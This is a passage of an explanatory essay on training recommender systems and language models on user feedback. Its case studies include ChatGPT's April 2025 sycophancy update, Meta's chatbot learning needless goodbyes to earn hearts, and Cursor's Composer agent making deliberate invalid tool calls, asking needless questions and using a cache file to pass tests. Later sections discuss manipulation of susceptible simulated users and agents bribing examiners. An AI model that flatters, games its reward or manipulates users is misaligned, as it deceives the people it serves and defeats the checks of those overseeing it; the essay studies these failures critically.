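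The best evidence on whether such requests have any effect comes from *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), in which Meta's engineers describe the system behind "Your Algorithm." The system stores a user's additions and removals separately from the interests it infers, so later behavior can't silently override them. That addresses the complaint from Mozilla's volunteers that unwanted videos always came back. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5 percent of the displayed interests accurate.

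To test whether requests changed the feed, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with progressively more parts removed. They measured the share of newly added interests for which a user got at least one matching video later the same day. Removing the extra ranking points for new interests lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points, removing reserved places near the top by 11.1, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos by 13.7. So requests do change what people see. But one matching video counts as a success, and the test doesn't measure whether people were happier with their feeds. Even an accurate interest may be one the user wishes they spent less time on.

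Another Meta system goes further and lets people type, speak or tap to change their feeds. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, report that it improved relevance and user sentiment in large randomized tests. A language model scores how well each post matches the user's stated preferences, and the system removes posts that clearly conflict with them. It ranks the rest by

final score = α × (match with stated preferences) + (1 − α) × (predicted engagement).

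Suppose a user asks for gardening posts, and the recommender scores each post as α × match + (1 − α) × predicted engagement, where match measures how well the post fits the request. A gardening post has a match of 0.9 and predicted engagement of 0.2, while a celebrity post has a match of 0 and predicted engagement of 0.6. The gardening post ranks first only if α is above about 0.31. The company chooses α, so it still decides how much weight the request gets relative to engagement.

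Outside Meta, *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) reports a three-month test on a large Asian shopping site that compared typed commands with menus of reasons for disliking an item. Commands did better, and the gain was largest, at 3.3 percent, among people who had given negative feedback 20 to 49 times. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd found typed requests valuable and not significantly more effort. One started with a detailed request, then realized, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want." People who built their own social media feeds in *Bonsai* (2025) wanted to adjust them while scrolling and to see which instruction had put each post there.

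Volunteers in small studies are more willing to write instructions than most people are. Participants in the 2024 workshop had predicted that most users would be reluctant to write them, since so few click even a simple button. Plain-language controls let users express more, but they help only those who know what is wrong with their feed and take the trouble to say so.

### Learning what each person's reactions mean

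A system could instead try to learn more from the reactions people already give. Some people like nearly everything they see, and others comment only when they are annoyed, so using the same fixed weights for everyone will misjudge how satisfied some people are. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) proposes IGL-P, which learns a separate reward for each user. It assumes that a recommendation leaves the user satisfied (a reward of 1), indifferent (0) or dissatisfied (−1), and that the system observes only the user's reaction.

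IGL-P uses a person's reaction to infer which item they saw. Suppose the system picks one of ten pictures at random, so each has a 10 percent chance. A second model then predicts which picture was shown, based on the user and the reaction. If the user ignored the picture, the reaction provides little information, and the model might assign the correct picture a probability of 11 percent. If the user shared it, and this user shares only pictures of mountains, the model might assign it 35 percent.

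The method treats a reaction as meaningful when it more than doubles the picture's probability, in this case to over 20 percent. This threshold assumes that users are indifferent more than half the time when items are chosen at random. If so, knowing that a user was indifferent can at most double the probability of any picture, so a larger increase means the user cared about the picture.

A user who cares could be delighted or disgusted, so the system needs at least one reaction that is definitely negative, such as a dislike. It gives meaningful reactions of that kind a negative reward and other meaningful reactions a reward of 1. Many bad experiences produce no dislike, so the system makes the penalty larger. If one bad experience in four leads to a dislike, each dislike gets a reward of −4.

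Maghakian and colleagues tested IGL-P on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, which Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies as Windows Spotlight. Like Facebook's early weighting of the angry reaction, one version treated every meaningful reaction as satisfaction, and it produced about a third more dislikes than the existing system. The full version did not differ significantly from the existing system in clicks, likes or dislikes, but it had far fewer dislikes than a system rewarded only for clicks. Microsoft Research says IGL-P outperformed the reward that engineers had designed by hand, but in this test it only did about as well, which would still save engineers a lot of work.

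IGL-P assumes that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way about everything. This is false of someone who clicks "sad" both to comfort a friend and to condemn a politician. The method also infers satisfaction from immediate reactions, so it cannot detect regret that users never express. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps. It proves that total losses over T attempts grow roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). Halving the average loss therefore takes about 16 times as many attempts, which an agent with one user may never get.

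### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Better instruments don't help if a company ignores them. In Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a group of researchers and industry and policy experts proposed rules meant to make platforms optimize for long-term value to users:

- Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge their product teams.
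- Users could choose between recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and platforms would have to honor their stated preferences.
- Minors would get the long-term version by default, or a feed without personalization if the platform did not know enough about what benefits them.
- Platforms would continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them.

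The rule on defaults protects young people who never open the settings, which addresses the main weakness of controls. Year-long holdouts could reveal delayed effects like the one in Facebook's two-year experiment. Publishing the metrics used to evaluate product teams would show whether a company that says it values satisfaction rewards its staff for engagement.

The proposals leave platforms to define long-term value, which is the hardest measurement problem. A company could define it as retention, and a habit-forming feed would meet that definition. Publishing exact weights would also help creators game them. Holdouts would still not detect changes in what creators produce.

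Smaller companies would struggle to run informative holdouts, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute later acknowledged. If a service with 100,000 users surveyed all of them and 2 percent replied, it would have 2,000 answers, about a sixth of the number it would need to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

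## What has happened when language models were trained on user signals?

Since 2023, several companies have used clicks, reactions and return visits to tune language models, the software behind chatbots and coding agents. Recommender systems use the same kinds of signals, but the signals can act faster on a language model. A recommender chooses among posts that people have already written, so a bad objective changes the supply of posts only after creators notice what it rewards and adapt. A language model writes its own replies, so if training rewards flattery, the next version produces more of it.

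Most of these companies first train a reward model to predict how users would react to a reply, then use it to steer the language model toward replies with better predicted reactions. The reward model has the same role as the models that predict survey answers on YouTube and Facebook. If it overrates some kind of reply, the chatbot will produce more replies of that kind.

The gains in this table are the companies' own figures, except that the one for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI employees who spoke to The New York Times.

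| System | Signal | Reported gain | Fault | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's chatbots, 2023 | Conversation length, requests for another reply | Up to 30% higher retention | Longest conversations brought the smallest gain in retention | Combined signals tested in the same study |
| Meta's ad writer, 2024 | Clicks on ads | 6.7% higher click rate | Overlong text | Fixed in training |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Heart reactions | 9.7% to 28% more hearts | Needless goodbyes, less helpful replies | Left to future work |
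| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs up and thumbs down | More daily return visits in tests | Flattery and agreement | 5 days for one version, over 4 months for the one before it |
| Cursor's coding agent, 2026 | Users' responses to its work | 2.28% more edits kept | Broken tool calls, needless questions | Not published |

### Chatbots that kept people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. For each message, the system generated four possible replies, and a reward model picked the one to show. The language model stayed the same, so the system could only choose among replies the model already tended to write.

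Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of the reward model on the app's records. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The team tested all three on new users for 30 days, against the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
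|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. One possible reason for the weaker retention is that people also send many messages when the replies keep missing the point, much as the YouTube viewer looking for a boxing match had to click on four videos.

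Chai also asked for star ratings on 5 percent of replies. Of the ratings it received, 84 percent were the maximum of four stars, so most of the information was in the low ratings. A reward model trained to favor four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained only to penalize one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7 percent.

Irvine and colleagues judged the chatbots by these ratings and by users' behavior, but neither measure can show whether the people who kept returning were better off. Replika, an earlier companion app, illustrates the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. When the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage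 depression and suicidal thoughts. Those users would have counted as retained whether the app was helping them or making them dependent.

In 2020, Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff argued about whether to allow it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

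### Ads rewarded by clicks

Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes sales and profit. In 2024, Meta tested a language model trained on a signal close to these. The model, AdLlama, suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text, and its reward came from the click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

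Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several texts with the same image and the same audience. For any two such texts, the researchers could therefore mark the one with the higher click-through rate as the better one. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained AdLlama to maximize

score from the reward model − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

where α and β are fixed weights. The drift term keeps the model from moving too far from the way it wrote before training. Jiang and colleagues added the length term because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

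The live test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It compared AdLlama with a model that Meta had trained to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate, with roughly 3.3 percent of views leading to a click instead of 3.1 percent. Based on the published standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, so they seem to have liked the suggestions.

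Advertisers mostly want purchases, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a proxy. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Milli and colleagues' model of ranking weights has the same trade-off, in which it can be better to give more weight to a plentiful signal than to one that tracks the goal more closely. But an ad, like a misleading YouTube thumbnail, can get more clicks by promising something the product doesn't deliver, and the higher click-through rate would be treated as an improvement.

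AdLlama had limited opportunity to go wrong in this way. Meta trained it once, on records of ads that had mostly run before the tool existed, so the model never learned from how its own ads performed. An advertiser also had to select each text before users saw it. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly training the model on the performance of generated ads, which would help it discover new kinds of ad but would also give it more chances to find wordings that attract clicks for the wrong reasons.

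### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these "love" reactions. They argue that the expert raters who usually judge replies may not share everyday users' priorities. Silver and Sutton make a related objection to human prejudgement.

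The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5 percent higher odds. These are correlations, and people who like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to return.

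Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. To give their reward model enough examples to learn from, Han and colleagues raised that share to 10 percent in the million replies they trained it on. They used the model to score ten versions of the chatbot, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave each version hearts. This is an easier task than predicting survey answers, for which one platform reported a correlation of 0.2, because averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of the error that makes a single reaction hard to predict. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the test could not show how reliable the scores would be if a chatbot were trained to raise them.

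Meta then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
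| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95 percent range from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

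The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model didn't account for the fact that the conversation had usually ended already. In one test conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

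Chai's signal had lengthened conversations and Meta's cut them short, so a reward for user reactions doesn't always produce a chatbot that tries to hold people's attention. The fault that training produces depends on what else accompanies the reaction, so it is hard to predict from the name of the signal.

Safety scores also fell. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model scored refusals low. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such examples out of the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the decline. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones.

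Staff discovered the goodbyes by reading conversations, a method that Han and colleagues say doesn't scale to a large system. They classify only the aggressive version as visibly reward hacking, meaning it earned a high reward in a way that defeated the reward's purpose. Yet goodbyes had nearly tripled in the moderate version too. Their practical remedy was to keep the weight on hearts low. For the future, they propose counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which might allow "bye" when a conversation is really ending.

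### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Meta measured the problems its user signal caused in test versions. A similar fault at OpenAI reached everyone who used GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, among other things.

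The result was sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The new version flattered people and also supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial in isolation, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

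An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the total reward is the main score plus w times the thumbs score, the candid reply earns more as long as w is below 0.75. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.7 doesn't change which reply earns more, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 puts the flattering reply ahead. Several small changes in the same direction could therefore pass separate tests and still cause a problem when combined.

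Users' approval was an obvious source of the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored well-written replies that confirmed a misconception above more accurate ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams traced the flattery to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI's published account treats user feedback as one likely cause among several.

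OpenAI tested several candidate versions on small groups of users before the release. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well on the standard tests of ability and behavior. But the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI released HH, giving the favorable results more weight than the impressions of a few experts.

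OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained publicly almost at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a failure. It changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

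Facebook took one to four years to fix faults that promoted harmful posts. OpenAI fixed its fault faster, partly because the fault was obvious in single replies and OpenAI had an earlier version of its model ready to restore.

### The version before it was sycophantic too

The five-day repair dealt with only the worst version. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had not attracted comparable public protest.

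OpenAI had received warnings about the chatbot's behavior. In March, Altman and other leaders got many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

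In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more often. Researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found GPT-5 safer, though it still handled some things poorly, such as harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI therefore took more than four months from the release of GG to repair the milder but longer-lasting fault.

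The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often sycophancy caused a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. This estimate doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed either.

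Harm to a group this small would barely affect a test's averages. In a hypothetical test with 100,000 people, only about 70 would have been in this group, and some of them might have given the new version a thumbs up.

The tests had another weakness, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' immediate approval, then judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These tests also measure approval, so a model that earns it by flattering people will pass them. Expert testers provided the independent check, and the company overruled them.

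In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, to add a test phase with volunteers, and to stop releases based on expert judgment even when the numbers look good. The changes in the second account would have affected HH more directly, because long-term satisfaction is hard to measure and daily return visits, the longer-term signal OpenAI had at the time, had also favored HH.

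### What OpenAI counts as success

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told The New York Times that this was controversial at the time because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used their demos. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It adds that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

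The company had good reason to reject time spent as a goal, the same reason Google's search engineers gave in the argument over the bow-tie video. But the claim about return visits is hard to accept after HH, a version that people came back to more often even though OpenAI judged it to be worse for them.

Some evidence links heavy chatbot use with harm. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. People who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that the use caused the outcomes. But it suggests that a company can't assume its most frequent users are its most satisfied ones.

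OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to bring users back. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals," according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that such signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

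Schechner and colleagues' article also describes the training behind that increase. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization," or LUPO. It made the chatbot more popular, but early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the chatbot unsafe, but engineers kept using them because GPT-4o was so successful.

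Users' reactions to GPT-5 support the same conclusion. Some found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had slowed after GPT-5's release, and that OpenAI's leaders credited two later updates with a recovery. Those updates made the personality warmer and improved its performance on work tasks, so the effect of warmth alone is unknown. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users by then. OpenAI missed its target of a billion by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

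When OpenAI set out its advertising principles in January 2026, it repeated that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," PPC Land reported. But advertising gives the company a new reason to want people to stay. OpenAI has not published how it weights its reward signals, so outsiders can't check how much users' approval counts in training.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes software for programmers, including Composer, a language model that works as a coding agent. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026 Cursor described a method for training Composer continually on what happens after it acts. This is closer to Silver and Sutton's proposal than the way any of the chatbots were trained.

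Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they wanted to train on real use to avoid the errors of a simulated user. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where it is fairly easy to reproduce a computer but hard to reproduce the person giving instructions.

Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from its work with users.
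2. Software converts users' responses into rewards. Daily Dose of Data Science gives as examples whether the user kept an edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.
3. The training system adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become much worse.
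5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor uses a five-hour cycle so that nearly all the data comes from the version it is training. Feedback on an older version is a less reliable guide to improving the current one, because the two behave differently. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps. Even fresh data is so noisy that each update needs a very large amount of it.

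In live tests on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The gains are about as small as those from reinforcement learning on YouTube, but a company that can release several versions a day may be able to build up many of them.

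Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call because it seemed useless. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate, and so avoided the penalty.

This can happen without the model intending it. Suppose that on some hard task, the model makes a real attempt 95 percent of the time and a broken call 5 percent of the time, and that most of the attempts fail. Training makes failed attempts less likely but never does the same for broken calls, because the system throws those examples away. Since the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, broken calls can gain some of the probability that failed attempts lose. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken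 calls and counting them as failures.

The second fault was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and a reply without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. To use invented numbers, if a good edit earned 1 point, a bad one lost 2, and a question earned 0, an edit with a 60 percent chance of being good would earn 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points on average. Composer would score higher by asking a question, and after the user answered, it might still score higher by asking another.

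Programmers want an agent to ask when a request is unclear, but this reward never made asking another question worse than attempting an edit, no matter how many the agent had already asked. The agent edited less and less often until staff monitoring the system noticed the decline and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not report how long either fault lasted or how many users it affected.

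Meta's chatbot had asked too few questions because its reward, like Composer's, didn't measure whether the user needed them. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question, but users usually gave Meta's chatbot hearts at the end of a conversation, so asking a question made a heart less likely.

A new version of the model can appear every five hours, but the reward changes less often. In both cases, Cursor's engineers had to find the fault and rewrite the reward themselves. Frequent model updates also give a fault more opportunities to grow before anyone notices.

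### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores data. They also argue that a hack is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition."

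That last step is true but does little to support the argument, because the hard part is finding a reward that captures what users want. Goodrow used the same phrase in 2011 when he argued that longer viewing meant happier viewers.

The broader claim is somewhat persuasive, because programmers soon notice when an agent keeps asking questions, and politeness won't hide code that doesn't run. Simulated training lacks this check from users. For example, to train a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from existing programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them, using automatic tests to judge the result. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature, the line that specifies its inputs, from a leftover cache file, and the tests could not detect that it had done this.

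But Cursor's own examples don't show users catching the hacks. Staff monitoring revealed the excess questions, and monitoring also revealed the shortcuts in the simulated tasks. The questions presumably annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't change the reward enough to stop the decline in edits.

GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument because users liked the fault. A conversation about a business idea has no equivalent of code that fails to run. If the idea is bad, the user may lose money a year after giving the reply a thumbs up. Real users did expose HH within days, which partly supports Jackson and colleagues, but they did so through public complaints. The signals that OpenAI used for training and testing had favored the update. The less extreme version stayed in use for months.

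Real users are therefore a good safeguard when they can recognize the fault, it harms them before they give feedback, and the reward reflects their objection. Composer's broken tool calls met the first two conditions but not the third, because Cursor was discarding the evidence. Sycophancy often fails to meet the first two.

Coding doesn't always meet the conditions either. A user may keep an edit that contains a security flaw because the program appears to work and nobody has examined it closely, and the edit would then count as a success. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, but such a flaw could take months to cause trouble.

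Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours or less often. Each response would then concern a finished piece of work, which is easier to judge than a single edit, and Cursor is adapting its training for this change. But it would also have fewer responses with which to notice a problem, and each would come after the agent had done much more work.

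## Does the comparison hold for more capable agents?

Silver and Sutton have in mind agents that pursue a person's goals for months or years, with far more freedom than a feed or a coding assistant. The platforms' history bears on such agents only by analogy. As an argument, the analogy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Silver and Sutton's design is essentially the platforms' design, in which a system maximizes measured quantities and user feedback changes what it maximizes.
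2. On the platforms, this design repeatedly rewarded things that users did not want, and companies often took years to correct it.
3. The causes lay in the design, and were not peculiar to feeds, advertising or a few companies.
4. Greater capability will not remove those causes or let people correct faults before they do serious damage.
5. Therefore, agents rewarded by grounded signals will develop similar faults, and people will correct some of them too late.

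The companies' own documents support the second premise well, although experiments on users found smaller harms than many critics expected. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long cited recommender systems as a warning. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks does best by making people's preferences more predictable, which may mean making their views more extreme. He wrote that this had already happened, but the evidence is thin. A later paper on induced preference shifts, by Carroll and colleagues including Russell, found the effect only in simulation.

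Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon recommended work on recommender systems partly as practice for aligning more powerful AI (*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, 2019). With Jonathan Stray and two others, they later reviewed how companies had changed their recommenders to serve values such as well-being and accuracy (*What Are You Optimizing For?*, 2021). They found that companies usually dealt with one problem at a time, by training a classifier on human labels, and seldom involved users. YouTube's treatment of borderline videos fits that description. Training a classifier for each problem would be harder with an agent that can go wrong in many more ways than a feed can.

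In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano predicts that machine learning will make people much better at achieving what they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they care about, such as less crime. This argument, which he calls "You get what you measure," doesn't depend on recommender systems. If it is right, the platforms are only an early example of a general problem, and the third premise would hold even if Facebook and YouTube had been unusually badly run.

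### Is it the same design?

Silver and Sutton's proposal closely resembles what the platforms did, except for who adjusts the reward. But both researchers have since started companies, and what they build may differ from what they proposed in the paper.

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) cites a person familiar with his thinking, who said the company's aim is "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had hired six additional cofounders by September 2026. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why their firm, Sequoia, invested, and describe an agent that uses no human data and learns from the consequences of its actions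 "in a world built to teach it."

Huang and Lin don't say what the agent's reward will be, but in an artificial world the designers can define success themselves, as they could when Silver's earlier systems learned to play Go. That kind of training has little in common with a platform that learns from likes. The comparison would become relevant once the agent left its artificial world and worked for people whose goals nobody had programmed.

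Sutton's company, Oak Lab, may follow the paper more closely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, it aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton and his cofounder argue that agents need to do this because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Like a recommender system, an agent that keeps learning while it works for people could learn whatever behavior its users' signals reward.

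### What could make agents easier to correct

Users tell an agent their goal, such as learning Spanish, whereas YouTube has to infer it from their behavior. The agent's developer still has to translate that goal into numbers, but is less likely to optimize for something the user never wanted.

Some of the signals available to agents are also better than clicks. A Spanish exam measures knowledge of Spanish much better than a click measures whether an evening was well spent, but exams are rare. Under Milli and colleagues' rule, which weights each signal by its faithfulness divided by its error variance, a weaker signal can outweigh an exam if it is observed often enough. Suppose an exam has a faithfulness of 0.9, a day's practice time has 0.2, and a single observation of either has an error variance of 1. Over six months the agent gets one exam result and 180 days of practice times. If the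 daily errors are independent, averaging them cuts the variance to 1/180. The exam's ratio is then 0.9 and practice time's is 0.2 × 180 = 36, so practice time should get 40 times the weight.

The numbers are invented, but Meta made a similar choice when it trained its ad writer on clicks because purchases were too rare. The rule also assumes that nobody manipulates the signal. An agent rewarded mainly for practice time could raise it by nagging, or by setting exercises that take a long time and teach little.

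An agent can also learn bad behavior when its operator doesn't depend on advertising. Cursor had no advertising motive for its coding agent to make broken tool calls or ask needless questions, but the agent learned to do both. A company that charges for an agent loses money if customers decide it is useless, so it has less reason to tolerate a fault that wastes their time. A different business model is therefore more likely to reduce how long a fault lasts than to prevent it. Charging users also doesn't remove the wish for growth, which led OpenAI to set targets for daily users.

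The best reason for optimism is that a language model can understand a complaint. A user who clicks "not interested" can't explain why, but if a user writes, "Stop waking me at five, I'm exhausted," an agent can change its plan the same day. Learning as much from weekly ratings could take more than a year.

An agent can understand a complaint without acting on it. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of a man queuing for ice cream. An observer can work out what the man wants and how he will get it without wanting him to have it. An agent's reward determines how it uses its knowledge of people, and that knowledge also helps it identify complaints it could talk a user out of. In an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the few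 who were susceptible while behaving normally with the rest.

### What could make them harder to correct

A recommender system can only rank existing items. An agent may be able to send messages, spend money and run programs, so it has many more ways to raise a measurement without serving the goal. Byrnes imagines an agent that spends five years trying to improve someone's Spanish exam results by accumulating money, hiring tutors and bribing or threatening the examiner. That would take abilities and access well beyond a tutoring app's, but a much weaker agent could steer the user toward an easier exam.

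Agents will also plan further ahead. Silver and Sutton want them to take steps that are harmful in the short term if these bring benefits later. This makes complaints harder to interpret, because a good exercise program and a dangerous one may both leave the user sore and annoyed in the first week. Changing the reward at the first sign of discomfort would prevent the agent from carrying out the long plans that are supposed to make it valuable, but waiting for months of complaints could let a harmful plan continue all that time.

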